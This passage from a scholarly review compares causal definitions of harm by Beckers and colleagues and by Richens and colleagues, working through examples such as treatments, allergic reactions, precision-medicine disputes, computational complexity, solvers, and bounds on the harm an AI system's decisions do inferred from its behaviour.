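Bob's utility is 1 if *AB* = 1, 0 if only *EB* = 1, and 2 if neither equals 1. These equations are the same as those for the car and the fence, apart from the scale of the utilities. So if the default is that nobody attacks Bob, then under the definition of Beckers and colleagues the thief and the shooter, like the car, each harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him.

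Richens and colleagues think that the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not. They reach these verdicts by counting the act's effect on Eve only in the shooter's case. If the theft's effect on Eve is ignored, Bob would have had $2 instead of $1 without the theft, so the theft did $1 worth of harm. If the shot's effect on Eve is included, Bob would have died under torture without the shot, which is worse than what happened, so the shot did no harm.

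The two sides agree more than this suggests. Richens and colleagues accept that the shot was also harmful if we ignore its effect on Eve, and they say that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no unambiguous answer. Each side therefore has one sense in which both actions were harmful and another in which neither was. But Beckers and colleagues report both verdicts, while Richens and colleagues choose the one they consider morally relevant. For the shooter, they choose the total effect because Alice fired in order to stop Eve.

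Beckers and colleagues object that this is a moral judgement, not a judgement about harm. We can test this by exchanging the motives. Suppose a friend takes $1 from Bob because only that will make him notice the thieves in time. In the other case, suppose a hired killer who knows nothing about Eve shoots Bob just before the torture would have begun. Bob ends up as he did with the original motives, but many people would now excuse the theft and condemn the shooting. This supports the objection, since a motive can affect blame without affecting what happened to Bob.

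The stories also differ in the options Alice has, regardless of her motives. In the shooting story, she can only shoot Bob or let the torture happen. In the theft story, nothing prevents her from warning Bob about Eve. If we add this option and assume a warning would have saved his money, then the theft strictly harmed him, while the shot still did not. Strict harm then gives the verdicts that Richens and colleagues want, without our having to ask a separate question about each story.

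They could reply by stipulating that Alice had no way to warn Bob. The theft would then no longer be a strict harm. Worse, if Alice had decided not to steal, her decision would have strictly harmed Bob, because he would have lost $2 instead of $1. It is hard to believe that a thief harms someone by deciding not to rob them, though the same conclusion is sensible for the friend, who could have saved Bob a dollar.

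### A choice between two children

In the remaining example, a person chooses between two children, and each option saves one child and lets the other die. Let *X* be the number of the chosen child, and let *L*₁ and *L*₂ be 1 if the first and second child live, respectively. Suppose the default for the person choosing is that both children live, which has a utility of 1. The utility is ½ if only one child lives, whichever it is, and 0 if neither does. The person chooses the first child.

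| Change | Held fixed | Who lives | Chooser's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | The first child | ½ |
| *X* = 2 | Nothing | The second child | ½ |
| *X* = 2 | *L*₁ = 1 | Both | 1 |
| *X* = 2 | *L*₂ = 0 | Neither | 0 |

H1 holds, the third row satisfies H2, and H3 holds because the second row is no worse than the first. According to Beckers and colleagues, choosing the first child therefore strictly harms the chooser. Choosing the second would too, by the same reasoning. In the car example, one option was a harm but not a strict harm, whereas here strict harm gives no reason to prefer either option.

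If the children's survival is part of the outcome and can't be held fixed separately, neither choice harms the chooser. Either choice still strictly harms the child who dies, since that child would have lived if the chooser had decided differently, and we need no witness to show this.

The example also bears on the claim by Richens and colleagues that witnesses don't matter to strict harm. The case of the drowning soldier showed that this claim fails when the alternative would have been exactly as good as what happened. The choice between the children is a tie between two different outcomes, and Batman's heart attack is a tie between two routes to the same death. In both cases H3 holds, but there is strict harm only if we may use a witness. Batman's case is the better counterexample, because using *L*₁ as a witness in the children's case is disputable.

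Strict harm also depends on whether a tie is exact. If the chooser slightly prefers the first child to survive, choosing that child is no longer a strict harm. Or suppose that being killed by the cannonball would have been slightly more painful for Batman than the heart attack, and that *O* includes this pain. If we may still hold fixed that he did not bleed heavily, the heart attack still harmed him, but the harm is no longer strict.

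This casts doubt on the view of Beckers and colleagues that harm and strict harm rarely differ. A real backup is seldom exactly as bad as what it would have replaced. Whenever the backup is even slightly worse, preemption can produce harm that is not strict.

In the companion paper, Beckers and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to measure strict harm could set the amount to zero whenever H3 fails. Bob's injury lowered his utility by 0.5, so the amount would be 0.5 if the collision would have been exactly as bad as hitting the fence, and zero if it would have been slightly worse.

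## How much harm: default utility compared with default action

Hitting the fence left Bob with a utility of 0.5 instead of 1, so it seems natural to say that the car did 0.5 units of harm. Beckers and colleagues get this number from a general formula. Suppose that X = x rather than X = x′ caused the outcome o rather than o′. The harm relative to this contrast is

max(0, min(*d*, u(o′)) − u(o))

For each contrast, the amount of harm is how far the person's utility falls below the default or the utility of the alternative outcome, whichever is lower, with a minimum of zero. If an event has several contrasts, its harm is the largest of these amounts. For a single event, the harm is above zero exactly when H1 and H2 hold, so the formula measures how much harm an event did without changing which events count as harmful.

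Alice's $100 restaurant bill shows why the formula needs both limits. The waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so the customary $20 tip gives *d* = 0.20. Alice leaves $1, which gives the waiter a utility of 0.01.

- If she has $5 in her wallet, the best she could have done for the waiter is 0.05. This is below the default, so the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.
- If she has $30, she could have left more than the customary tip, so the default sets the limit. The harm is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19.

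The waiter gets the same dollar either way, but in the second case Alice caused much more of the shortfall.

When the default is an interval, Beckers and colleagues measure harm from its lower end and benefit from its upper end. In the birthday example, the interval runs from $15 to $20. If the child's utility is the price of the present in dollars, a guest who brings a $12 present but could have brought a $15 one causes 3 units of harm. A guest who brings a $25 present instead of nothing causes only 5 units of benefit, even though the child's utility is 25 higher than it would have been. With a default interval, benefit minus harm need not equal the change in utility.

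When the outcome is uncertain, the simplest approach is to multiply the harm in each context by its probability and add the results. For example, the drug keeps a disease stable (utility ½), while the operation cures the patient (utility 1) with probability 1 − *p* and kills the patient (utility 0) with probability *p*. If the default is full health, the drug does ½ a unit of harm to a patient the operation would have cured. The operation does ½ a unit of harm to a patient it kills, since the drug would have given that patient a utility of ½. The expected harms are therefore ½(1 − *p*) for the drug and ½*p* for the operation. Beckers and colleagues instead give ½ and *p*, which ignores the limit set by the alternative. On either calculation, the operation is less harmful if *p* is below ½.

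If the patient is used to the drug and the default utility is ½, the drug does no harm and the operation's expected harm is still ½*p*, so minimizing harm favours the drug however small *p* is. Beckers and colleagues count this as a merit, because it captures the idea that people should not risk disaster when something good enough is guaranteed. But few patients would refuse a complete cure because of a one-in-a-million risk of death, so a sensible rule would have to consider benefits too.

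### Measuring loss against a default action

Richens and colleagues compare what happened with the result of a default action, ā. If someone did a and the outcome was y, the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

The sum covers every outcome y\* that the default action might have produced and weights each by its probability given what actually happened. (The full version also accounts for background facts and lets utility depend on the action.) Harm is thus the expected loss compared with the default action, counting only cases in which the default would have been better, and benefit is the expected gain, counting only cases in which it would have been worse. Averaging over the possible outcomes of action a gives the harm or benefit to expect before acting.

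These definitions lead to a simple identity:

expected benefit − expected harm = expected utility of a − expected utility of ā

Benefit minus harm equals the net change in utility, because every gain counts as benefit and every loss as harm. Someone who maximizes expected utility is therefore willing to do one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. To allow for more caution, Richens and colleagues subtract λh from the utility, where h is the harm and λ is the person's "harm aversion". With λ = 2, it takes more than three units of benefit to justify one unit of harm.

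They tried this on doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, using a model other researchers had fitted to clinical trial data. The default was a dose of zero. Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. A lower dose could avoid 90% of the expected harm while giving up only 2% of the improvement in symptoms.

Sometimes we want to ignore part of what the default action would have changed. Richens and colleagues describe a badly designed trial in which patients who do not get the drug receive extra care. Comparing how treated patients did with how they would have done in the other group gives the total benefit, which understates the effect of the drug itself. To find the direct benefit, we compare how they did with how they would have done without the drug but with only the care they actually received. The path-specific version of the measure generalizes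 this by letting the user choose which causal paths to count. Along the other paths, variables respond as if the actual action had still taken place.

Holding the extra care fixed has the same effect as using it as a witness. Beckers and colleagues' definition takes the greatest harm across all possible witnesses, while Richens and colleagues leave the choice of paths to whoever is asking. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives a modeller a lot of freedom to tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply that statisticians also have to choose a baseline, and sometimes a set of paths, before they can measure the effect of a treatment, and nobody expects the definition of a treatment effect to specify those choices.

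### The two treatments

Both sides have applied their measures to Treatments 1 and 2, which have the same survival rate although only the second ever kills a patient. Richens and colleagues model the patients with three independent traits:

- 50% are robust, and recover even without treatment;
- 40% are resistant, and get nothing from Treatment 1;
- 20% are allergic, and die if they take Treatment 2, which everyone else survives.

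Patients who are resistant and not robust die after Treatment 1, and they make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of all patients. The same fraction die after Treatment 2, all of them allergic. If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, the expected harm is the probability of harming a patient.

When the default action is no treatment, the measure of Richens and colleagues agrees with the counterfactual test. Treatment 1 has a harm of 0. Treatment 2 harms only the patients who are both allergic and robust, so its harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and Treatment 2 a benefit of 0.4, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both. This equals the rise in survival from 0.5 to 0.8, so the identity holds.

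Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and compare each option with all the others. Of the 20% of patients who die after Treatment 1, 80% are not allergic to Treatment 2 and would have survived with it, so the harm of Treatment 1 is 0.16. Treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, including those who would have died of the disease, because it preempts the disease as the cause of death. Its harm is therefore 0.2.

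They do not calculate the harm of leaving patients untreated, but it follows from the same model. Without treatment, half the patients die. Of these, 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% are both resistant and allergic, so neither treatment would have saved them. The other 92% could have been saved, so the harm is 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46.

| Option | Survival | Harm compared with no treatment | Harm with being cured as the default utility |
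|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Beckers and colleagues find it unacceptable to assign zero harm to no treatment because, they say, this makes treating nobody preferable to Treatment 2. That would follow if the only aim were to minimize harm. But Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the expected utility, which gives 0.5 for no treatment and 0.8 − 0.1λ for Treatment 2, so no treatment is preferable only if λ is above 3.

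Richens and colleagues object in turn to assigning Treatment 1 a harm of 0.16. Treatment 1 never makes a patient worse off than no treatment would, and researchers usually measure a medicine's harms against a placebo. If another drug would have worked better for some patients, doctors call the first drug less effective for them, not harmful. The 0.16 also depends on which other drugs exist. If nobody had invented Treatment 2, the harm of Treatment 1 would be 0. Richens and colleagues accept that comparing with the best option may suit a doctor who can tell in advance how each patient will respond. Such a doctor could save 80% of the patients who die after Treatment 1.

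### The patients whom nothing could save

On Beckers and colleagues' measure, the two treatments differ only because of the 4% of patients who are resistant, allergic and not robust. These patients die whichever option the doctor chooses. Without them, each treatment leaves 16% of patients dead who would have survived under some other option. Beckers and colleagues count the 4% towards the harm of Treatment 2, because it kills these patients before the disease can, but not towards the harm of Treatment 1, because they think there is no event one could hold fixed to save them.

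Whether there is such an event depends on how Treatment 2 affects allergic patients. If it attacks the disease in everyone, the allergic reaction is a separate side effect. An allergic patient who died after Treatment 1 had no such reaction, so we can hold that fact fixed and switch the patient to Treatment 2. The drug then clears the disease and the patient lives. Treatment 1 was therefore a cause of the death, and its harm rises to 0.2. But if Treatment 2 does nothing against the disease in allergic patients, they would die of the disease even without the reaction, and the harm stays at 0.16.

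The harm of each option under three ways of modelling the case is:

| Model | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variables between treatment and survival | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Separate variables for the reaction and for death from the disease; Treatment 2 does not work in allergic patients | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| The same variables; Treatment 2 clears the disease in everyone | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

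Treatment 1 is less harmful only in the middle row. The equations of Richens and colleagues do not determine which row is right, because they specify only that allergic patients die after Treatment 2. The last row is at least as natural as the middle one, because Treatment 2 works in every non-allergic patient, whatever their other traits.

This weakens Beckers and colleagues' claim to explain why doctors prefer Treatment 1. That preference seems unlikely to depend on how Treatment 2 affects the disease in patients it kills. A more obvious reason is that Treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered without it, and the rival figure of 0.1 counts exactly those people.

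### A rare reaction to a standard drug

Default actions also have a problem, because the default action can itself cause harm. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a doctor prescribes a standard and very reliable drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, although by accident. But the most obvious default action is to prescribe the standard drug, as the doctor did, and no action is harmful compared with itself. A default utility avoids this problem because it need not be the utility of any particular action. If the default is the patient's condition before the reaction, H1 and H2 both hold.

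Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a doctor follows the guidelines by giving Treatment 2 and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. They use "no treatment" as the default action because they are asking what the drug did to the patient, rather than whether the doctor did what was expected. Their formula then gives a harm of 0.5, since half of allergic patients would have recovered untreated.

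In another case, the guidelines require Treatment 1, but the doctor gives no treatment and the patient dies. The default is now Treatment 1, and the harm is 0.6, the chance that the treatment would have worked. If a bystander with no duty of care does not treat the patient, the default is no treatment and the harm is 0.

Beckers and colleagues ask what makes an action a legitimate default, and argue that defaults have little point if any action can be one. Richens and colleagues answer that a question about harm usually implies a comparison, and that the default action is only a baseline, which need not be morally right or harmless.

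This is a reasonable answer for the rare reaction, where the drug can count as harmful for one purpose but not for another. A fund that compensates injured patients regardless of fault needs to know whether the drug left this patient worse off than no drug would have. A disciplinary board needs to know whether the doctor did worse than a competent colleague would have.

A default utility cannot distinguish a doctor who neglects a patient from a bystander. If the same patient dies for lack of the same treatment, the outcome and the default utility are the same, so both did the same harm. Beckers and colleagues can say that only the doctor is to blame, and they also appeal to blame when they discuss Batman in the case where Eve robs Robin. A default action distinguishes the two, but only because someone has already decided what each of them should be compared with.

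### Benefit and harm in precision medicine

A clinical trial could not tell the two treatments apart, because it would show only that each raises survival from 50% to 80%. Those percentages are compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.2 on Richens and colleagues' measure, depending on how many of the patients who die after treatment would have recovered without it. Richens and colleagues use the fact that survival rates don't determine harm to prove a general result about objectives that depend only on actions, circumstances and outcomes. Under mild conditions, for any such objective there is some environment in which pursuing it leads to needless harm, meaning that another action would have had at least as high an expected utility and done less expected harm.

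The same gap is central to a dispute about precision medicine, which aims to fit treatments to individual patients. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that researchers can learn more about individuals by combining trials with data on people who chose their own treatment. Suppose a drug kills 10% of the people assigned to it in a trial, but nobody who chooses to take it dies. The people who would die from it must be avoiding it, so their choices provide information about how individuals respond.

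Mueller and Pearl want doctors to consider two probabilities. The probability of benefit, P(B), is the chance that a patient would recover with treatment and die without it. The probability of harm, P(H), is the chance that the patient would die with treatment and recover without it. Their critics read them as recommending treatment if and only if

P(B) > (1 + λ) P(H)

This is Richens and colleagues' rule for choosing whether to treat, with no treatment as the default. If λ = 0, it reduces to the standard rule of treating whenever treatment raises the average chance of recovery, because that increase equals P(B) − P(H).

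*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) defends the standard rule and calls the new approach "dangerously misguided". It rejects the premise that we should care about what would have happened under a treatment the patient did not get. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) adds that when the outcome is death, a policy based on counterfactual harm will in general let more people die. For example, if the only alternative to Treatment 2 is no treatment, P(B) = 0.4 and P(H) = 0.1, so anyone with λ above 3 would withhold the drug. For every 100 patients, withholding it saves 10 whom it would have killed but lets 40 die whom it would have cured.

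In their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud argue that the two approaches always agree about whether harm is present. In the simplest case, the data can prove that P(H) is above zero only if treatment lowers the average chance of recovery among the people who would choose it or among those who would not. An analyst can find such a group without any counterfactual probabilities. The dispute therefore matters less for detecting harm, but a doctor with a positive λ also needs to know how large P(H) might be.

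Beckers and colleagues say that their objections to Richens and colleagues also apply to Mueller and Pearl, and that the standard rule has the usual limitations of maximizing expected utility. In this simple setting, though, their own measure leads to the standard rule if the default is recovery and neither option preempts anything. Treating a patient has an expected harm of P(H), and withholding treatment has an expected harm of P(B), because a patient who dies for lack of treatment is harmed too. Treating is therefore less harmful whenever P(B) is greater than P(H). Giving extra weight to the deaths that treatment causes requires something more, such as a privileged default action or a measure that counts preemption.

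### Are such preferences coherent?

Another objection is that giving harm extra weight leads to absurd choices. In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) imagine someone who has to choose between two guns, one with a 1/6 chance of killing them and the other with a 1/7 chance. Suppose choosing the first gun scores 1 point if it doesn't kill them and the second would have, while choosing the second scores half a point in the reverse case. If the two results are independent, the first gun has an expected score of 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and the second has ½ × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42, so maximizing the expected score means choosing the more dangerous gun.

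Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same numbers can make sense in other cases. A judge might release a defendant rather than impose bail, even though bail would slightly lower the chance of a new arrest, because the judge gives more weight to harm the state does than to harm it fails to prevent. They prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory if what we rank includes what would have happened under every option. The preferences can violate the axioms if we rank only what actually happens.

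This also explains the cycle that Sawant and Stensrud found among three tuberculosis treatments, which arises when each pair of treatments is compared separately and the baseline changes from pair to pair. With one fixed default action, every treatment gets a single number, so the treatments can be ranked without a cycle. But consistency is a weak defence of this approach, because the person who picks the more dangerous gun may have consistent preferences and still be making a terrible choice.

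### Deciding without knowing the exact harm

Dawid and Senn also object that P(B) and P(H) are usually unknown, so a rule based on them has little use. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, reply that a doctor does not need the exact values. The rule is equivalent to treating when P(H) is less than the average gain in recovery divided by λ, so an upper limit on P(H) below that value is enough to justify treatment under the rule.

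They illustrate this with a trial that both sides have used, in which 49% of treated patients and 21% of untreated patients recover. The average gain is 0.28, so with λ = 2 the rule is to treat if P(H) is below 0.14. Watson and Beckers add invented data on patients who chose for themselves whether to be treated and calculate how large P(H) could be under different assumptions.

| Evidence and assumptions | Highest possible P(H) | Decision with λ = 2 | λ up to which treatment is justified |
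|---|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0.21 | Undecided | 1.33 |
| Trial and patients' own choices | 0.16 | Undecided | 1.75 |
| The same, if treatment lowers no type of patient's chance of recovery | 0.115 | Treat | 2.44 |
| The same, if treatment never kills anyone who would have recovered | 0 | Treat | Any |

The assumption in the third row is weaker than the one in the last row because Watson and Beckers allow for chance. A patient may recover on one occasion and not on another, even when all the causes are the same. The assumption rules out types of patient for whom treatment makes recovery less likely, but an individual patient may still do worse with treatment by chance. In Dawid and Senn's example of data that leave P(H) unknown, the rule with λ = 2 recommends treatment even without this assumption.

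However, allowing for chance makes P(H) a strange measure of harm. Suppose a drug has no effect and a patient has a 50% chance of recovery with or without it. In these models the two outcomes are independent, so there is a 25% chance that the patient would die with the drug and recover without it, which gives this harmless drug a P(H) of 0.25. Watson and Beckers suggest using this background level as a guide when setting λ. That may give sensible decisions, but it means accepting that the drug does not cause much of what P(H) counts as harm.

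### Adding up harm across people

The debate concerns one patient at a time, while health policy affects whole populations. Beckers and colleagues think adding up everyone's expected harm can mislead in two ways. First, people do not always take small probabilities at face value. In their example, driving at 80% of the speed limit halves the risk of a fatal crash and does less expected harm, yet most people prefer to drive at the limit. Beckers and colleagues therefore allow a weighting function that can lower or raise probabilities. Second, a sum does not reflect who is harmed. Harming 1,000 people at random seems different from harming 1,000 people from one poor minority, so they add a fixed penalty if the average harm in a group named in advance exceeds the population's average by more than a set amount. They leave the choice of weights and penalty to policymakers. Copying the weights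 people actually use would be risky, because after the attacks of 11 September 2001 many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result.

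## Computing a verdict: search, missing models and approximations

Adding up the harm to a population requires a verdict on each person in it. To compute a verdict, a program needs:

- the variables, their possible values and the equations;
- the context;
- the event to test and the alternatives to it;
- the utility of each possible outcome for the person;
- the default utility.

With these, applying the definition is mechanical. But there may be too many possibilities to check, and often nobody knows the equations.

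### Counting the possibilities

Suppose the variable for the event has *r* possible values, and the model has *k* internal variables besides that one and the outcome. Then there are *r* − 1 alternatives and 2ᵏ witnesses, so a direct search computes at most (*r* − 1) × 2ᵏ outcomes.

In the five-variable model of Batman's death, the only alternative to the heart attack is no heart attack. The program can hold any combination of *C* (the cannonball hits him), *S* (his heart stops) and *K* (the cannonball kills him) at their actual values of 1, 1 and 0. This gives 1 × 2³ = 8 possibilities:

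| Held fixed | Does Batman live without the heart attack? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| *C* | No |
| *S* | No |
| *K* | Yes |
| *C* and *S* | No |
| *C* and *K* | Yes |
| *S* and *K* | No |
| *C*, *S* and *K* | No |

A program that tried small witnesses first could stop at the fourth row, but it would have to check every row to show that an event did not meet H2.

The length of the search depends much more on the number of variables than on the number of options. With 100 possible values for the event instead of two, the search would be 99 times as long. With 20 variables that could be held fixed instead of three, it would have to cover about a million witnesses, and with 40, over a trillion.

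If we consider only but-for causes, the program doesn't need witnesses and computes one outcome per alternative. It makes sense to run this quick test first, because if a single event passes, the program doesn't have to search for a witness.

Testing several events together, such as two simultaneous shots, takes more work. If *m* events each either happen or don't, there are 2ᵐ − 1 alternatives to what happened, and the program must also check that no smaller group of these events would be enough (AC3).

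### How hard the problem is in general

A cleverer method might avoid most of this search. In the May 2026 revision of their companion paper, Beckers and colleagues show that no method is likely to do so in every case. They prove that deciding whether an event did harm is "DP-complete", a term that builds on two better-known classes of yes-or-no problems:

- **NP** contains problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.
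- **co-NP** contains problems for which every "no" has such a proof.

A problem is in DP if its answer is "yes" exactly when an NP problem and a co-NP problem both have the answer "yes". Harm fits this description because an alternative and a witness that lead to a better outcome prove that H2's comparison holds (the NP part), and a smaller group of events that would suffice proves that minimality fails (the co-NP part). A DP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in DP. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case of a DP-complete problem in polynomial time.

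Halpern had already proved that deciding actual causation is DP-complete, so Beckers and colleagues only had to show that deciding harm is at least as hard. To any causal model and a statement φ that is true in it, they add an outcome variable that is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. They give these outcomes utilities of 0 and 1 respectively and set the default utility to 1. H1 then holds automatically, and H2 holds exactly when the event caused φ. A fast method for deciding harm would therefore also be a fast method for deciding causation. The result also covers strict harm, because the actual outcome is the worst one and so H3 always holds.

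For a single event, AC3 holds automatically and the problem is in NP, but it can still be hard. Suppose a switch is off, and each of the variables *A*₁ to *A*ₙ is true if the switch is on and false if it is off. A person is well off exactly when the switch is on and any given logical formula about these variables is true. Turning on the switch makes every *A* true except those we hold at their actual value, false, so each witness produces a different combination of true and false. If the default is being well off, leaving the switch off harmed the person exactly when some combination makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the standard example of a hard problem in NP.

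Computing the *amount* of harm is complete for the class FP^NP[log n]. Problems in this class have a value as their answer, rather than a yes or no. A computer can solve them in polynomial time if it can also get instant answers to a few NP questions. The number of questions can grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size, *n*. To compute harm, the program lists the possible amounts in order and uses each question to check whether the true amount is at least the middle one, which halves the list. With 1,000 possible amounts, about ten questions are enough.

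To show that the amount of harm is as hard to compute as anything in this class, Beckers and colleagues use the problem of making a formula true with as many true variables as possible. Their printed proof has a gap, because it changes all the variables together, and including those that did not need to change violates AC3. The switch avoids this. Let the person's utility be the number of true variables if the switch is on and the formula is true, and −1 otherwise, with a default of *n* + 1. If the formula can be made true, the harm of leaving the switch off is one more than the largest possible number of true variables, so the theorem still holds.

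### Are real models small enough?

These theorems concern the worst cases. In their original paper, Beckers and colleagues expect models of harm to have few variables, each with few values, so that a program can check every possibility. In the revision they add that symmetry should help with large policies. For example, three yes-or-no traits determined how patients responded to Treatments 1 and 2, so there were eight types of patient. Eight calculations for each treatment would cover a million patients. This works only if patients do not affect one another, so it would not work for most vaccination policies.

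Richens and colleagues doubt that small models are typical. Even their simple model of aripiprazole doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes, and real clinical decisions can involve many outcome variables and a sequence of actions. They point out that people often use machine learning because they can't list all the possibilities. Limiting the definition to problems where they practically can would exclude most uses of machine learning.

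A continuous dose by itself adds little difficulty. If the model has no variables between the dose and the outcome, checking H2 only requires finding out whether some other dose would have been better for this patient, which standard optimization methods can often do. Long sequences of treatments are harder because the number of possible plans grows so quickly. A doctor who chooses among five treatments every day for 30 days has about 10²¹ possible plans.

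Grouping similar values and leaving out unimportant variables makes a model simpler. A model of a self-driving car, for instance, can have one variable for whether the car hit the fence instead of thousands for what its cameras recorded. But simplifying a model can change the verdict. A model whose only doses are "none", "low" and "high" cannot show that 19 milligrams harmed a patient who would have done better on 17. In Batman's case, leaving out *K* reversed the verdict on the heart attack. Someone therefore has to check that the omitted details make no difference, which may require the larger model.

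### Solvers

Many hard problems have large instances that computers can solve quickly. Programs called SAT solvers look for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, and they can often rule out huge numbers of combinations without trying them one by one. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) uses a SAT solver to check whether something is an actual cause in models that have no loops and only true-or-false variables.

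To put Batman's case into this form, we specify that there is no heart attack, the cannonball hits him and he lives. Each variable in between may either follow its equation or keep its actual value. The solver finds the witness without listing all eight candidates. In it, *S* must follow its equation and become 0, while *K* must keep its actual value of 0.

Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *From Checking to Inference*, treated computing actual causation as an optimization problem. Their programs check a candidate cause and identify which part of it is minimal. The checks took seconds on models with more than 8,000 variables, where a direct search would be infeasible. Another program looks for a cause without being given a candidate.

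These tools check for causation, but they are simple to adapt to harm. A single event meets H2 exactly when it is an actual cause of the person's utility being no higher than it actually was. To find the amount of harm, we can repeat the check with higher levels of utility, up to the default.

The definition of causation also affects how hard the problem is. Under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, a program that has found a promising witness must also check the extra sufficiency condition, which puts the problem in a class believed to be harder than DP. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses the modified definition partly for this reason. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* instead combines witnesses with Pearl's probabilities that a cause was necessary and sufficient, and does not aim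 to reproduce Halpern's definition exactly.

### Witness maps

Sometimes we want a list of every cause instead of a check on one event, for example if an investigator doesn't yet know which events to test. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, give a method that provably finds all the actual causes of an outcome and nothing else. It works backwards from the outcome:

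1. Suppose the outcome did not happen, and use the equations to find every combination of values compatible with that.
2. Build a map of the sets of variables worth changing or holding fixed. Starting from the outcome, repeatedly either keep a variable or replace it with its direct causes.
3. Divide each set into a candidate cause and a witness. Look for a compatible combination in which the context and the witness have their actual values.
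4. Discard any candidate that contains a smaller successful one.

Step 1 covers all the alternative values together, so the program doesn't have to try them separately in step 3. In the story of Suzy and Billy, which has the same equations as Batman's death, the method finds two causes, Suzy's throw and her rock hitting the bottle. For Batman, these correspond to the heart attack and his heart stopping.

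The number of tests can still grow exponentially. Each variable that affects the outcome can be in the candidate, in the witness or in neither, so with *a* such variables there are fewer than 3ᵃ tests. The maximum is 65 for the four variables in the Batman example, compared with eight for testing the heart attack alone, and about 4.8 million for 14 variables. If we limit the size of both sets, the number of tests grows only polynomially.

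Woydt and colleagues tested the method on 390 randomly generated models with 3 to 15 internal variables, each either true or false. It finished every one on a computer with 32 GB of memory. With 15 variables, it took an average of 0.3 seconds for models with few connections between variables, 18 seconds for those with a moderate number and 773 seconds for those with many. In models with at least ten variables and a moderate or large number of connections, shortcuts that do not affect the result eliminated over 97% of the map on average.

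With 16 variables, the program ran out of memory. Each extra true-or-false variable doubles the number of combinations to store, so doubling the memory allows only about one more variable. An approximation uses less memory by storing the possible values of each variable separately. It can safely rule out a candidate, but a candidate that passes needs a further check.

The solvers handled far larger models because they search for one cause at a time. That is enough for most questions about harm. For example, we don't need to list the other causes of Bob's injury to decide whether a car's software harmed him.

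### When nobody knows the equations

Woydt and colleagues' method and the definition of harm both require a complete set of equations, but data often fit more than one set. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, construct an example in which an AI system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects their recovery. They give two sets of equations that predict the same blood pressures and recoveries under each treatment. Their predictions differ if another drug sets everyone's blood pressure to the same level. Under one set, 20% of patients then recover with the first treatment and 80% with the second. Under the other, 80% recover with the first and 40% with the second.

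Witnesses can raise the same difficulty, because they hold a variable at a value it might never have taken under the alternative. Records of what happens under each option may not show what would happen with the variable held at that value.

A partial solution is to apply the definition to every plausible model. If the verdicts all agree, we don't need to know which model is right; otherwise, the result is a range. Richens and colleagues similarly explain how to calculate upper limits on their measure of harm when the equations are unknown. They also discuss neural networks that learn to answer questions about what would have happened, in areas such as medical imaging. But if two sets of equations fit all the data equally well, training a network on that data can't determine which is right without further assumptions.

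### What behaviour reveals about an AI system's model

Even if the true equations are unknown, an AI system may act as if it uses its own causal model. Applying the definition of harm to that model would show what harm the system's decisions do according to it. Bellot and colleagues ask how much of this an outside observer could learn from the system's behaviour.

The paper assumes that the system maximizes expected utility according to its internal model, and that this model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the environment where people observe the system. The paper calls such a system "grounded". It also assumes that the system tries each option at least some of the time, so that the observer can see the results.

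In an appendix, they define a "causal harm gap" for a decision *d*₁ compared with a baseline decision *d*₀. It is the probability, according to the internal model, that *d*₁ would have led to a harmful outcome in a case where the system chose *d*₀ and no harmful outcome occurred. Let *p*₁ and *p*₀ be the observed probabilities of the harmful outcome after *d*₁ and *d*₀ in the same circumstances. If these are the only two options, the bound they derive simplifies to

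(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀) ≤ causal harm gap ≤ *p*₁ / (1 − *p*₀)

We replace a negative lower limit with 0 and an upper limit above 1 with 1. (The lower limit printed in the theorem has a misplaced subscript, but the proof leads to the one given here.) The observer doesn't know how many of the cases that went badly after *d*₀ would also have gone badly after *d*₁. The gap is at its lower limit if all of them would have, and at its upper limit if none would have.

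For Treatment 2 compared with no treatment, the harmful outcome is death, *p*₁ is 0.2 and *p*₀ is 0.5, so the causal harm gap is between 0 and 0.4. In Richens and colleagues' model of the patients, the gap is 0.2 because one in five of those who would recover untreated is allergic to the treatment. Without that model, observing the system's prescriptions would not narrow the range, however many were observed.

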